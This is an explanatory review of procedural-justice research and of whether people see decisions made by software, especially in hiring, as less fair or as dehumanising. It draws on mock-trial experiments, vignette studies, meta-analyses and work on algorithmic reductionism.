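# Procedural justice and automated decisions: is impersonal treatment by software seen as fair or as dehumanising?

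## What makes a decision procedure seem fair?

Procedural justice is the fairness that people see in how a decision is made, apart from its result. A defendant can lose in court and still think the trial was fair. Psychologists began to study such judgements systematically in the early 1970s, at first with mock trials, and from the 1980s organisational psychologists applied the idea to hiring, pay, performance reviews and dismissal. The same research now bears on automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which software does the evaluating, the choosing or both. These are now common in hiring. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys of American personnel professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Lenders also use software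 to decide who gets a loan.

Some applicants complain that automated decisions reduce them to a number, while others are relieved that no interviewer had the chance to dislike them. Psychologists developed the theory that might explain both reactions before such software existed, with judges, police officers and managers in mind.

### Thibaut and Walker's mock trials

*Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis* (Thibaut and Walker, 1975) distinguishes two kinds of control that people can have in a dispute. Process control is control over the presentation of evidence and arguments, and decision control is control over the verdict. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, uses this distinction to classify the familiar ways of settling a dispute. People who bargain with each other keep both kinds of control. In mediation, they give up some process control but can still refuse the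 settlement. In an adversary trial, where each side's advocate presents its case to a judge, the parties keep process control but lose decision control. In a purely inquisitorial trial, a neutral official gathers the facts and rules on them, so the parties have neither kind of control.

Thibaut and Walker tested versions of these trials on students. In one experiment, which Diamond and Zeisel describe in a 1977 review of the book, participants were accused of business espionage in a made-up case. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and some to believe they were innocent, and left the rest unsure. Then they held an adversary or an inquisitorial trial and announced a verdict. Both the accused and the onlookers favoured the adversary trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany shared that preference, even though French and German courts are closer to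 the inquisitorial model. A later experiment from the same group, *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980), led 111 male students to believe they were charged with something they knew they had not done. Those who had an adversary trial found the verdict fairer, more accurate and less biased.

Another of the experiments separately tested three features of the adversary trial: it has two attorneys where the inquisitorial trial has one, each attorney sides with a client, and the client picks the attorney. Each feature added about equally to the parties' satisfaction, but onlookers cared only that there were two attorneys. This difference matters for research on software because many of those experiments ask people to judge decisions about somebody else.

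Diamond and Zeisel raised serious objections to the experiments. Lawyers on the European continent propose evidence and question witnesses after the judge has finished, so the experimental "inquisitor" badly misrepresented their system, and college students may be less willing than other adults to hand a decision to a third party. The experiments therefore cannot show that American courts are better than French ones. A trial that feels fairer also does not necessarily bring out more truth. MacCoun reports that Thibaut and Walker's adversary format gave decision-makers a more lopsided selection of the available facts, although it also reduced the influence of their earlier prejudice in an experiment that Diamond and Zeisel praise. The narrower finding that has held up is that people think a procedure fairer when they can put their case, even if someone else decides. Robert Folger, a psychologist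 who studied how people share out rewards, named this chance "voice" in 1977.

### Leventhal's six rules

Voice is one feature of a procedure among several. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist of rewards, proposed a fuller list of what people look for:

- Consistency: the procedure works the same way for everyone and does not change from one day to the next.
- Bias suppression: the decision-maker's self-interest and preconceptions have no influence.
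- Accuracy: the decision rests on as much good information and informed opinion as possible.
- Correctability: there is some way to change or reverse a wrong decision.
- Representativeness: the procedure takes in the concerns of the people whom the decision affects. Most researchers file voice under this rule.
- Ethicality: the procedure fits the moral standards of the person judging it.

Bobocel and Gosse point out in *Procedural Justice*, a 2015 handbook chapter, that Leventhal's list of rules was mostly informed guesswork when he wrote it, but evidence came later. In 1986, Jerald Greenberg asked managers what had made their own performance reviews fair or unfair, and several of their answers matched the list, including consistent standards and the ability to appeal. Research also supported Leventhal's expectation that the weight of each rule would vary with the situation.

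In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tyler counted four studies that had compared Leventhal's rules, and all four found that consistency mattered most. One of them found that consistency between people mattered more than consistency over time. Tyler also interviewed 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things contributed independently to their sense of fair treatment: whether the authorities tried to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to be heard, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Consistency was not among them, probably because judging it requires a comparison, and a driver stopped by an officer does not know how the officer treated other drivers.

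The rules can also conflict. In Tyler's example from criminal sentencing, a judge who fits each sentence to the individual offender has to give different sentences for the same crime, and so is less consistent. Software that scores people by a fixed formula favours consistency over fitting the decision to the individual.

In 1993 Stephen Gilliland adapted the general theory to hiring, and researchers on automated hiring still start from his model. It has ten procedural rules in three groups. The formal rules are that the test relates to the job, applicants get a real opportunity to perform, they can ask for reconsideration, and the employer runs the test consistently. The information rules require feedback, an explanation of how selection works, and honesty. The interpersonal rules cover the manner of the person who runs the process, two-way communication, and whether the questions are proper.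 Gilliland thought that applicants judge the procedure as a whole by how well the employer follows these rules, and that this judgement affects whether they accept an offer and how they see the employer and themselves. He suspected that how easily people can fake their answers and how invasive the questions are also matter in hiring.

### The result, the procedure and the treatment

In ordinary speech, people mix up several kinds of fairness. SIOP's *Justice Lecture Notes* (2024), teaching material from the American society for organisational psychologists, separates two of them with an example. You and a friend apply to a temp agency. You think you are better qualified, but your friend gets the job. If that alone bothers you, your complaint is about distributive justice, the fairness of the result. If you then learn that the woman who made the decision is your friend's aunt, you have a complaint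 about procedural justice, because she bent the rules for a relative.

An interviewer can follow a fair procedure and still treat an applicant rudely. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag introduced the term interactional justice for the fairness of a person's treatment during a decision. They worked from business students' accounts of looking for jobs and found that the students cared about four things: truthfulness, respect, proper questions, and a justification for the outcome. Later researchers, particularly Greenberg, split the idea into interpersonal justice, which is about respect, and informational justice, which is about explanation.

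Jason Colquitt turned the resulting four-part scheme into a questionnaire in 2001 that is among the most widely used in the field. People answer on a five-point scale from "to a very small extent" to "to a very large extent". The questions below are paraphrases.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | The result | Does the result reflect the effort you put in? Does your performance justify it? |
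| Procedural | The way of deciding | Could you express your views? Was the procedure free of bias? Could you appeal? |
| Interpersonal | Respect | Did the decision-maker treat you politely and with dignity? |
| Informational | Explanation | Was the decision-maker candid? Did you get a thorough and reasonable explanation? |

People do not separate the four dimensions as cleanly as the theory does. MacCoun cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which ratings of procedural and distributive justice correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that they always move together. Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015) themselves point out another limitation in *Adding the “In” to Justice*, which is that the questionnaire asks how far someone kept the rules but not how far someone broke them. When they interviewed 50 executive students about fair and unfair supervisors, the unfair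 ones drew more hostility and more distraction from work, as well as longer and more qualified answers. A study in which software scores slightly low on keeping the rules may therefore miss how angry some people are.

Bies and Moag also thought that bad manners damage a person's view of the procedure only when that person holds the organisation responsible, rather than one rude interviewer. When software sends a cold rejection, there is no interviewer to blame, so the applicant probably blames the employer.

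### Why people care how a decision comes about

In 1979 Folger and his colleagues coined the term "fair process effect" for the extra satisfaction people feel when they have had a voice in a decision. The term now also covers the more general finding that people accept a bad result more readily when they think the procedure was fair. This is one of the more robust results in social psychology, and it appears in behaviour as well as in questionnaires. MacCoun describes a study of civil litigants in federal courts in nine American states whose cases had gone to non-binding arbitration. They could accept the award or go to a full trial. Their rating of the procedure's fairness predicted acceptance more strongly (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than the size of the award did (0.20).

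In the 1980s New Jersey sent small car-accident claims to arbitration to relieve its courts, but the cases took longer. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would have settled now chose to have a hearing. The reason they gave most often was that they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review, *An integrative framework*, concluded that procedure matters most to people who get an unfavourable result.

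There are two main explanations of why people value fair procedures. On the instrumental account, held by Thibaut and Walker and by Leventhal, people want fair procedures because these bring better or more accurate results. Voice then gives people indirect control over a decision they cannot make themselves, because they can make sure that the judge hears the fact that wins their case. Lind and Tyler set out the rival relational account in their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*. They argued that people draw part of their sense of worth from the groups they belong to, and see the way those in charge treat them as a sign of their standing. On this account, a hearing is valuable because it shows people that they count. Tyler and Lind later specified that people look for neutrality, trustworthy intentions, and signs of status such as politeness and respect for their rights.

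The instrumental and relational accounts predict different things. If people want a say only for what it can win them, a hearing after the decision is final should be worth nothing. On the relational account it should still help, and an experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley is the classic test. The relational account also implies that fair treatment matters more when it comes from people whose group one cares about, and MacCoun lists a number of studies that support this. Procedure has stronger effects on people who identify with the group, on people with a strong need to belong, and usually when the authority is a member of their own group. Lind and Tyler expected the instrumental and relational motives to operate together, which makes it hard to design an experiment that could count against either account.

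Wang and colleagues found a way to apply the disagreement to software. If applicants want a right of appeal because it reverses mistakes, they should want it more when a hiring system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejects 10%. If they value the appeal for what it expresses about their standing, they should value it roughly equally at either error rate. The relational account fits hiring awkwardly, since an applicant does not yet belong to the company. Its effects might be weaker there for that reason, or stronger because the applicant is asking to be let in.

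### One application, four steps

A decision about a person has four steps, and software may do any of them: collecting information, evaluating it, choosing, and telling the person. A program that records a video interview for a recruiter to watch only collects information, and one that emails the recruiter's rejection only tells the applicant, so neither makes the decision automated. Wang and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for evaluating and choosing. The AI decides alone, or it suggests and a person decides, or it screens applicants first and a person decides among those who pass. The last two both count as human involvement, but applicants who fail the screening are still rejected by the AI alone.

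Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse shift manager. Her CV shows eight years of similar work, then an eighteen-month gap when she was nursing her father. The company turns her down.

Suppose a recruiter made the decision. He does poorly on consistency, because he reads the morning's first CVs carefully and the last ones in a hurry, and he may forgive a gap in one and hold it against another. He could do worse on bias suppression if he dislikes her accent or has a nephew among the applicants. His accuracy is mixed, because he can guess that a gap has an innocent explanation or ring her old employer, but he can also trust a hunch that is wrong. Representativeness depends on whether he interviews her, which would let her tell him about her father. If she phones to complain, he can look again, though people tend to defend their own choices. He fails on ethicality if he asks whether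 she plans to have children.

Now suppose software scored every CV on years of experience, skills and time since the last job, and rejected those below a cut-off. It would be almost perfectly consistent, because a fixed formula gives the same CV the same score at any time of day. It would also look impartial, since it has no relatives to favour and no grudges, though Newman, Fast and Harmon acknowledge in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair* that it may have absorbed the prejudices in past hiring data. Software may be more accurate than it seems. Newman and colleagues cite decades of research in which simple statistical models predicted better than experts, but argue that people will assume software works from incomplete information, because it turns qualities into numbers and drops the context. Whether the software meets the standard of ethicality depends on what the applicant thinks about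 machines judging people.

The software's obvious weakness is representativeness. The form has no box for her father, and even if it had one, she might doubt that the software could understand what she wrote there. Correctability is also weak because of the software's main strength, its consistency. If she submits the same CV again, she will get the same answer, but an appeal needs a person or system that can judge the case differently.

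She will also notice the weaknesses far more easily than the strengths. The missing box and the no-reply address are in front of her, but the consistency is spread over thousands of other applicants she will never meet, much as it was for Tyler's drivers in Chicago. A company can change this by adding a free-text field, an explanation or a review by a person, and researchers have tested such additions.

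### Mechanistic dehumanisation

People who dislike automated decisions often go beyond "unfair" and call them dehumanising. In *Dehumanization*, a 2006 review, Haslam proposed that dehumanisation takes two forms. The more familiar form, as in propaganda that likens people to vermin, denies them the qualities that separate humans from animals (language, higher reasoning, refined emotion and moral sense) and makes them seem like beasts. The other, which he calls mechanistic dehumanisation, denies them qualities that are typical of humans whether or not animals share them, such as warmth, emotional responsiveness, individuality and the capacity to act for oneself, and makes them seem like objects or automata.

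Dehumanisation does not require hatred. Haslam's examples include modern medicine, which critics fault for its reliance on technology, standard procedures that overlook patients' individuality, and the passive role it gives them. A person in that position feels interchangeable. This is a stronger complaint than reductionism, the belief that a procedure reduces a person to measurable quantities and ignores the rest. For example, someone can think a credit score is reductionist without being bothered by it.

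Haslam's catalogue is in tension with Leventhal's over standardised treatment. Such treatment satisfies the consistency rule, which came first in four studies of fairness, but critics also consider it a sign of dehumanisation. The same applicant could plausibly find a procedure that treats everybody identically both fair and dehumanising.

### How researchers measure the reaction

Most of the evidence on software comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write a short description of a decision and randomly vary one or two details, so that half the readers learn that a manager made it and half that a program did. All the readers then rate its fairness. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in the average ratings must come from the varied detail or from chance, and statistical tests can estimate how large a difference chance would produce. These experiments are less realistic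 than actual decisions, because the readers have lost nothing and are told that software decided, which real applicants may never learn. Wang and colleagues used a related method, the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several randomly varied features at once.

A field experiment randomises how people are treated in a real setting. For example, an employer might have software interview some applicants and a recruiter interview others, then record who turns up and who takes the job. The stakes are real, but employers seldom allow such experiments, and people's behaviour does not always reveal how they felt. Much of the older evidence from courts and workplaces comes from surveys without randomisation, which leave cause and effect less certain. MacCoun thinks the worry about artificial experiments is largely settled for procedural justice in general,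 because the basic effects recur across dozens of settings, but this may not hold for reactions to software.

To compare studies that use different rating scales, researchers convert the gap between two groups into an effect size:

d = (difference in means) / (pooled standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average, and pooling combines the spreads of the two groups into one figure. If readers on average rate a recruiter's procedure 4.5 on a seven-point scale and the software's 3.8, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.4, then d = (4.5 − 3.8) / 1.4 = 0.5.

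That number is easier to picture if we draw one person at random from each group and compare their ratings. Assume that both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ. The difference between the two ratings, the recruiter reader's minus the software reader's, then also follows a bell curve, with a mean of dσ and, because the variances add, a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that this difference is above zero is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For d = 0.5, the person who read about the recruiter gives the higher rating in about 64 of every 100 pairs. A d of 0.2, conventionally considered small, gives 56%, and a d of 0.8, considered large, gives 71%.

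## Does the same decision seem less fair when software makes it?

The same decision seems slightly less fair on average when software makes it, but the gap varies widely between studies. The best estimate comes from research on decisions at work. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 365 effect sizes from 73 samples totalling 24,578 people. Nearly all the studies were vignette experiments that compared a human decision-maker with software. *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025) includes a late draft of the article with the detailed results.

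The pooled results are correlations. If we code the human decision as 0 and the software's as 1, a negative correlation r means that software got the lower ratings. With two groups of equal size, r converts to the effect size d by

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so r = −0.13 becomes d = −0.26. The last column below gives the share of random pairs, one reader from each group, in which the human decision gets the higher rating.

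| What people rated | Samples | r | d | Pairs favouring the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness overall | 33 | −0.13 | −0.26 | 57% |
| Procedural justice | 26 | −0.14 | −0.28 | 58% |
| Interactional justice | 12 | −0.21 | −0.43 | 62% |
| Trust | 21 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 61% |
| Appeal of the employer | 22 | −0.16 | −0.32 | 59% |
| Intention to pursue the job | 10 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 57% |

The last column would be 50% if people didn't care who decided. The largest gap is in interactional justice, so people seem to mind how software treats applicants more than how it reaches its decision. I would not rely on this ranking, because it is based on 12 samples and the margins of error for interactional and procedural justice overlap.

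The questionnaires may also inflate that gap. "Did the decision-maker treat you politely?" is an odd question about a program that never spoke to anyone, and respondents who are unsure how to answer may give the program a low score. Too few studies measured distributive justice for Moritz to pool them.

The effects also vary widely around these averages. For overall fairness, Moritz estimates that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.16 within studies and 0.17 between them. Because variances add, the total standard deviation is √(0.16² + 0.17²), or about 0.23, nearly twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, software would seem fairer than the person in about 29% of comparisons.

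Some of the variation depends on what the software does. Across all the reactions, the correlation was −0.16 where software decided alone and −0.04 where it assisted a person, though the second figure could be due to chance. It was −0.14 among people who received the decision and −0.04 among those who worked with the software. These two results probably overlap, because the people who work with such software are often the recruiters it assists. Companies, though, lost about as much appeal when software assisted a person (−0.16) as when it decided alone (−0.13).

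Reactions were much the same whether the vignette mentioned "AI", an "algorithm" or "automation", and neither the average age of the sample nor its share of women made a reliable difference. For procedural justice, Moritz found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print clear results more readily than null ones. Correcting for it shrank the correlation from −0.14 to −0.11.

Three years earlier, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, pooled 67 effect sizes from 21 studies with 7,818 people. People again thought software less fair than a human decision-maker, and also more threatening. This confirms the later result only weakly, because the same team did both analyses and probably used many of the same studies. Both cover business settings, so neither can establish how borrowers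 feel about a lender's software.

### Mechanical tasks and human tasks

An influential experiment suggests that the answer depends on the task. For *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. After removing those who rushed or failed attention checks, Lee kept 228 of the 321 respondents. Each read one of four short stories about a worker, in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decision.

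Two of the stories involved what Lee called mechanical skills. In one, Chris is told which factory machinery to check, based on data about past breakdowns. In the other, a coffee shop calls Riley in at a few hours' notice because it expects more customers. The remaining two stories involved human skills, one in choosing which applicants to interview for an engineering job and the other in rating a call-centre worker from recordings of his calls. In a pilot survey, 21 people had expected algorithms to do slightly better at the mechanical tasks and managers to do better at the human ones.

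Algorithms seemed less fair than managers on the human tasks. Lee had expected the opposite, since those tasks leave more room for a manager's bias. Ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Task | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
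| Evaluating calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Lee's test statistics imply a d of about 1.2 for the fairness of choosing applicants and 2.4 for evaluating calls, several times the average in the meta-analysis. But a lower rating does not always mean that people think a decision is unfair. The algorithm that chose applicants scored close to the midpoint because about half of the people who read about it called it unfair and the other half found it at least somewhat fair.

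In their written explanations, readers who thought the algorithm unfair mostly said that it lacked intuition, hunted for keywords or missed qualities that are hard to measure, a complaint that Newman, Fast and Harmon later tested directly. Some found the experience degrading for the applicant: "He would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine." Those who defended the algorithm mentioned its speed and its freedom from favouritism. Readers of the manager's version mostly trusted his position, assuming that he would not have the job unless he was qualified.

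Lee concluded that people find algorithms and managers equally fair on mechanical tasks, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Each version had about 28 readers, enough to detect a large gap but not a modest one. The algorithm was rated less fair on both mechanical tasks, with a d of about 0.3 for maintenance and 0.2 for scheduling, which is about the size of the average gap in the meta-analysis. Another problem is that most readers of the scheduling story were annoyed by the short notice, whoever gave it.

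Moritz found no reliable difference between tasks. The correlations were −0.17 for interviews, −0.15 for screening applications and −0.18 for career development. This may not contradict Lee, because all three tasks might count as human ones in Lee's scheme. Moritz classed screening as the mechanical task of the three, but Lee's human task of choosing applicants consisted of reading CVs and personal statements. Moritz also suspects that the three tasks were too alike to show a difference.

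### Why the studies disagree

Outside personnel decisions, the results are more mixed. *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) reviews 58 studies from several disciplines. An earlier draft from 2021 describes 14 studies that compared software with people. In some, participants saw human decisions as fairer, in criminal justice, hiring and the division of shared tasks. Others favoured software, and two found no significant difference.

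Studies disagree partly because they ask different questions. When Helberger and colleagues asked survey respondents whether a human or a computer would make the fairer decision, 54% chose the computer and 33% the human. Respondents may have pictured a prejudiced official and an impartial machine, whereas someone reading about a particular manager has no reason to think him prejudiced. In an experiment that Kaibel and colleagues ran in Germany and the United States, the algorithm scored higher on consistency and the human on personableness, so measuring only one of these would have clearly favoured one over the other.

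The measures also differ in quality. Of the 39 studies in the draft, seven used a single question about fairness and 16 adapted scales that psychologists had written for human decision-makers. Computer scientists sometimes used "procedural fairness" to mean only whether the software uses acceptable facts, which is much narrower than Leventhal's rules. Almost all the studies came from Western democracies, 23 of them from the United States.

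Whether students see software as less fair than people depends on the decision. Starke and colleagues describe a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students thought university admissions by an algorithm were fairer than admissions by a human committee, in both procedure and result. But a 2025 study by Jones-Jang and colleagues found that students tend to think professors grade more fairly than AI.

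A third university study found no difference, and it is unusual because the decision was real. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran a field experiment in 39 courses at a German university. Students entered their preferences for presentation or project topics into an online tool, and the same procedure assigned the topics in every course. Students in 20 courses were told that an AI had assigned them, and students in 19 that the lecturer had. The researchers expected students to rate the lecturer more favourably. They collected data until the results were at least three times as probable under one hypothesis, a difference or no difference, as under the other. Among 329 students, the evidence favoured no difference in fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage. Telling students that the process was fair did not improve their ratings, which were more favourable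 when they liked their topic.

This is good evidence that a label alone does not always lower people's ratings. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because a dull presentation topic does a student little harm and matching topics to stated preferences resembles Lee's mechanical tasks. The researchers also assigned whole courses to each version, so if classmates influence one another's opinions, the sample is effectively smaller than 329.

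### What a vignette leaves out

Only three of the 53 studies behind the 2026 meta-analysis were field experiments. In the rest, people mostly imagined the decision. Lee's participants took about six minutes on average and earned a dollar. Real stakes could widen or narrow the gap. A rejected applicant might resent software more than a reader does, or might care so much about the job that the decision-maker hardly matters, as with the students and their topics. In an earlier laboratory study by Lee and Baykal, people divided up actual tasks and still found the algorithm's division less fair than a human one, so the gap is not limited to imagined decisions.

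Vignettes also give little information about the software. Lee told readers that an algorithm is a set of rules a computer follows and that it decided without human intervention, but not how accurate it was, what data it used or whether Alex, the applicant, could appeal. Readers had to make their own assumptions, and these differed for the algorithm and the manager. In the maintenance story, some readers did not fully trust the algorithm because computers have glitches, but nobody mentioned that a manager can make mistakes. The study therefore compared a presumably competent manager with a program of unknown quality. An employer that published its software's error rate beside its recruiters' might get quite different ratings.

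A third difficulty is that the people a decision targets may judge its fairness differently from those who observe it. Langer and Landers (2021), in *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, call these groups second parties and third parties. Lee's readers were all observers. Lee chose this deliberately because people tend to answer more honestly about somebody else than about themselves, but observers may overlook things that matter to the target. In Thibaut and Walker's mock trials, the accused cared about choosing their own attorney and the onlookers did not.

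Moritz tried to test this by comparing studies in which the decision affected the participants personally with studies in which it did not. The correlations were −0.14 and −0.10, a difference that chance could explain. But most people in the first group were only imagining that they had applied for a job, so the test mostly compares two groups of people reading hypothetical scenarios. Langer and Landers warn that heavy reliance on such vignettes may limit how far the findings apply elsewhere.

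### Before and after ChatGPT

Much of this evidence, including Lee's data from September 2016 and the 58 studies in the 2022 review, predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The 2026 meta-analysis covers studies published from 2019 to early 2025, so its average combines reactions from before and after that release. It includes no test of whether the gap changed with the year of publication. The sample roughly tripled between the two meta-analyses and the average stayed negative, so the newer studies have at least not reversed it.

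Recent university studies do not settle the question because they examined different decisions. Esch and colleagues, who began collecting data in the summer of 2023, found no gap in perceived fairness, while Jones-Jang and colleagues reported one in 2025. A direct test would repeat an old vignette word for word with a new sample.

Lee expected attitudes to change. People once thought that only humans could recognise speech, but they stopped thinking so when computers learned to do it, and the same might happen with judging applicants. Lee also raised the possibility that people will accept software in such tasks because they have come to see the tasks as mechanical and value them less.

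The reasons Lee's readers gave suggest that any shift would be partial. Someone who thinks software only matches keywords could change their mind after using a chatbot that can discuss a whole personal statement. But another reader objected that Alex should be judged by a human, not by mathematics, and that objection would still apply to a more capable program.

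## Why do people say that software reduces them to a number?

Job candidates complained of feeling like a number before employers used software to choose among them. Newman and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Boswell and colleagues, in which candidates disliked structured recruitment to the extent that it made them feel this way. They also report that Google's People Analytics department proposed using algorithms in hiring and promotion decisions. The department could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the engineers rejected them, and the department's head concluded that Google should "let people make people decisions".

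Newman's team call the belief behind this complaint algorithmic reductionism, which has two steps. In the first, quantification, people assume that software turns a person's qualities into numbers and drops whatever it cannot count. In the second, decontextualisation, they assume that the software cannot work out how the remaining facts fit together, because the dropped information connected them. For the warehouse applicant who nursed her father, the gap in her CV would become an 18 in a column for months out of work. The 18 is correct, but on its own it makes her look unreliable. The decision then seems unfair because it appears to rest on incomplete information, which breaks Leventhal's accuracy rule. People can hold this belief even about a program that does take context into account.

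### What people think software leaves out

In Study 1, 199 American workers on Mechanical Turk read that a company was promoting, or laying off, half its workforce. Either the division managers or an algorithm had picked the workers, taking "a variety of factors" into account. Participants rated the fairness of the algorithm's decision 4.21 on a seven-point scale and that of the managers' decision 4.92 (d = 0.50). The gap was about the same for promotions and layoffs.

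Participants then rated how much each of six considerations had influenced the decision. Three were easy to count (profitability, hours worked and client billing) and three were not (leadership, attitude towards clients and potential). On the countable ones, the algorithm and the managers scored almost the same, at 5.07 and 5.00. On the others, the algorithm scored 4.53 and the managers 5.43. Participants guessed that the algorithm had used about 7.5 factors in total and the managers about 6. They thought the algorithm used more information than a manager would, but too little of the kind they cared about.

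The average participant thought that the algorithm gave leadership and attitude some weight, but less than a manager would. Their rating of 4.53 is above the middle of the scale.

Newman's team then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. The algorithm's effect on perceived fairness did seem to pass through the belief about qualitative factors, even after they allowed for how unusual people found the procedure. This is weaker evidence than the fairness gap itself, because the team randomised the decision-maker but only measured the belief. Someone who dislikes algorithms for another reason might rate them lower on every question. In Study 2, the team ran a stronger test by also randomising the factors.

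### A new personnel policy at a university

Newman's team emailed more than 13,000 employees of a large private university about a new way of deciding on promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. The staff knew that personnel changes were coming but not what they would be. Each of the 1,654 people who completed the survey saw one of four organisation charts, in which either an "HR algorithm" or an "HR team" made the decisions using either quantitative factors (such as hours worked and project completion rate) or qualitative ones (such as leadership skills and potential for growth). The team call this a field experiment, and the employees had their own jobs in mind, but the university never introduced the policy.

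| | Fairness (1–7) | Commitment to the university (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| HR algorithm | 3.35 | 3.63 |
| HR team | 3.52 | 3.80 |
| Quantitative factors | 3.30 | 3.60 |
| Qualitative factors | 3.58 | 3.83 |

The choice of factors made more difference than the choice of decision-maker. Employees disliked being judged on hours and completion rates even by an HR team, so part of the complaint about software is a complaint about numbers, whoever uses them. The two effects added up without interacting, and an algorithm that weighed leadership and potential still scored lower than a team that weighed the same things. Newman's team take this as a sign that people expect software to leave out context whatever it measures. The result fits that explanation, but also any other objection to being judged by a machine.

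The gap between the algorithm and the team was small, with a d of 0.11. The HR team's version wins about 53 of 100 random pairs, against 64 for the managers in Study 1. Chance does not easily explain the difference. With two groups of equal size, the 95% margin of error on a small d is roughly

4 / √N

where N is the total number of people. That is 0.28 for Study 1 and 0.10 for Study 2, so the true effect probably lies between 0.22 and 0.78 in the first and between 0.01 and 0.21 in the second.

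The difference may be partly because the employees knew which factors counted. If people object to software because of what they assume it leaves out, telling them what it considers should shrink the gap. But in Study 4, participants learned far more about the procedure and the gap was still 0.39. The employees were also considering a policy that might affect their own pay, while the online readers read two sentences in which the word "algorithm" stood out.

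The most likely reason is that the human alternative was unattractive too. A central HR team that applies three criteria to thousands of staff is more like an algorithm than a manager who knows you. All four averages in the fairness column are below the midpoint of 4, so the employees disliked the policy in every version. If this explanation is right, an employer who automates an already impersonal procedure should expect a result closer to 0.11 than to 0.50.

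### Giving the software more to go on

In Study 4, participants rated an algorithm's performance review as less fair than a manager's even when employees could supply information missing from their figures. The study described salespeople who recorded short videos about their year, including the challenges they overcame, partly to put their sales figures in context. Either a manager or an algorithm then evaluated the videos and the figures. The 197 participants, all undergraduates, rated the manager's review 4.35 for fairness and the algorithm's 3.87. If one rating of each review were drawn at random, the manager's would be higher about 61 times in 100.

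Participants in this study imagined being the employee and rated how far they agreed that the process "would just reduce me to a number", which is close to the everyday complaint. On this and two similar questions, which measured quantification, the algorithm scored 4.80 and the manager 4.03, the largest gap in the study (d = 0.75). The algorithm also scored higher on decontextualisation, by 3.85 to 3.30. The statistical model fitted the order that Newman's team had proposed, in which quantification leads to decontextualisation, which leads to unfairness. Still, 3.85 is slightly below the midpoint, so on average these students did not agree that the algorithm would strip away context, though they thought it more likely to do so than the manager.

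To make the decision feel real, the researchers in Study 5 told 213 undergraduates that they were about to record a five-minute video interview and that the top scorers would be shortlisted for future job opportunities. Some were told that HR professionals would score the interviews, others that a proprietary algorithm would. Half the students also learned that scores would depend on the content of their answers and on non-verbal cues such as facial expressions, posture and tone of voice. The students had eight minutes to prepare, rated the process, and were then told that a technical problem had cancelled the recording.

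Knowing the criteria made students see the human evaluator as fairer (d = 0.46), but not the algorithm. Students who knew the criteria rated the human as fairer than the algorithm (d = 0.50), while those who did not know them rated the two about the same. Newman's team conclude that people doubt software can use the right information even when it has it.

The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. The extra paragraph told students that software would score their faces and posture, which may have worried them in a way that a person watching the same video would not have. A fairer test of openness would reveal criteria that people don't mind a machine judging. The algorithm and the human also tied in the other half of the sample, which needs explaining, because a general belief that software is reductionist should have shown up there too. Perhaps students find a stranger scoring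 a short video on unknown criteria about as reductive as a machine.

### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Newman's participants answered questions that the researchers had written. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wanted to hear people object in their own words. For *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, they brought 19 people into a laboratory in a small British city and asked them to think aloud about 15 invented cases. In each, a computer made a decision that went against someone: it refused a loan or a promotion, charged more for car insurance, froze a bank account, or bumped a passenger off an overbooked flight.

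Most cases came with one of four kinds of explanation. Take Sarah, a 35-year-old driver who does not qualify for the cheapest insurance.

- Input influence lists the facts about her that counted for or against her, and how strongly.
- Sensitivity tells her what would have changed the result, for example driving no more than 10% of the time at night.
- A case-based explanation describes a similar customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year.
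- A demographic explanation gives the share of women, or of people in their thirties, who qualified.

The remark in the title came from a participant who rejected any use of statistics to judge people: "This is just simply reducing a human being to a percentage." Another thought it unfair to compare a man with other people because "he isn't the same person". Both objected to judging an individual from data about a group, so giving the computer more data about the group would not satisfy them.

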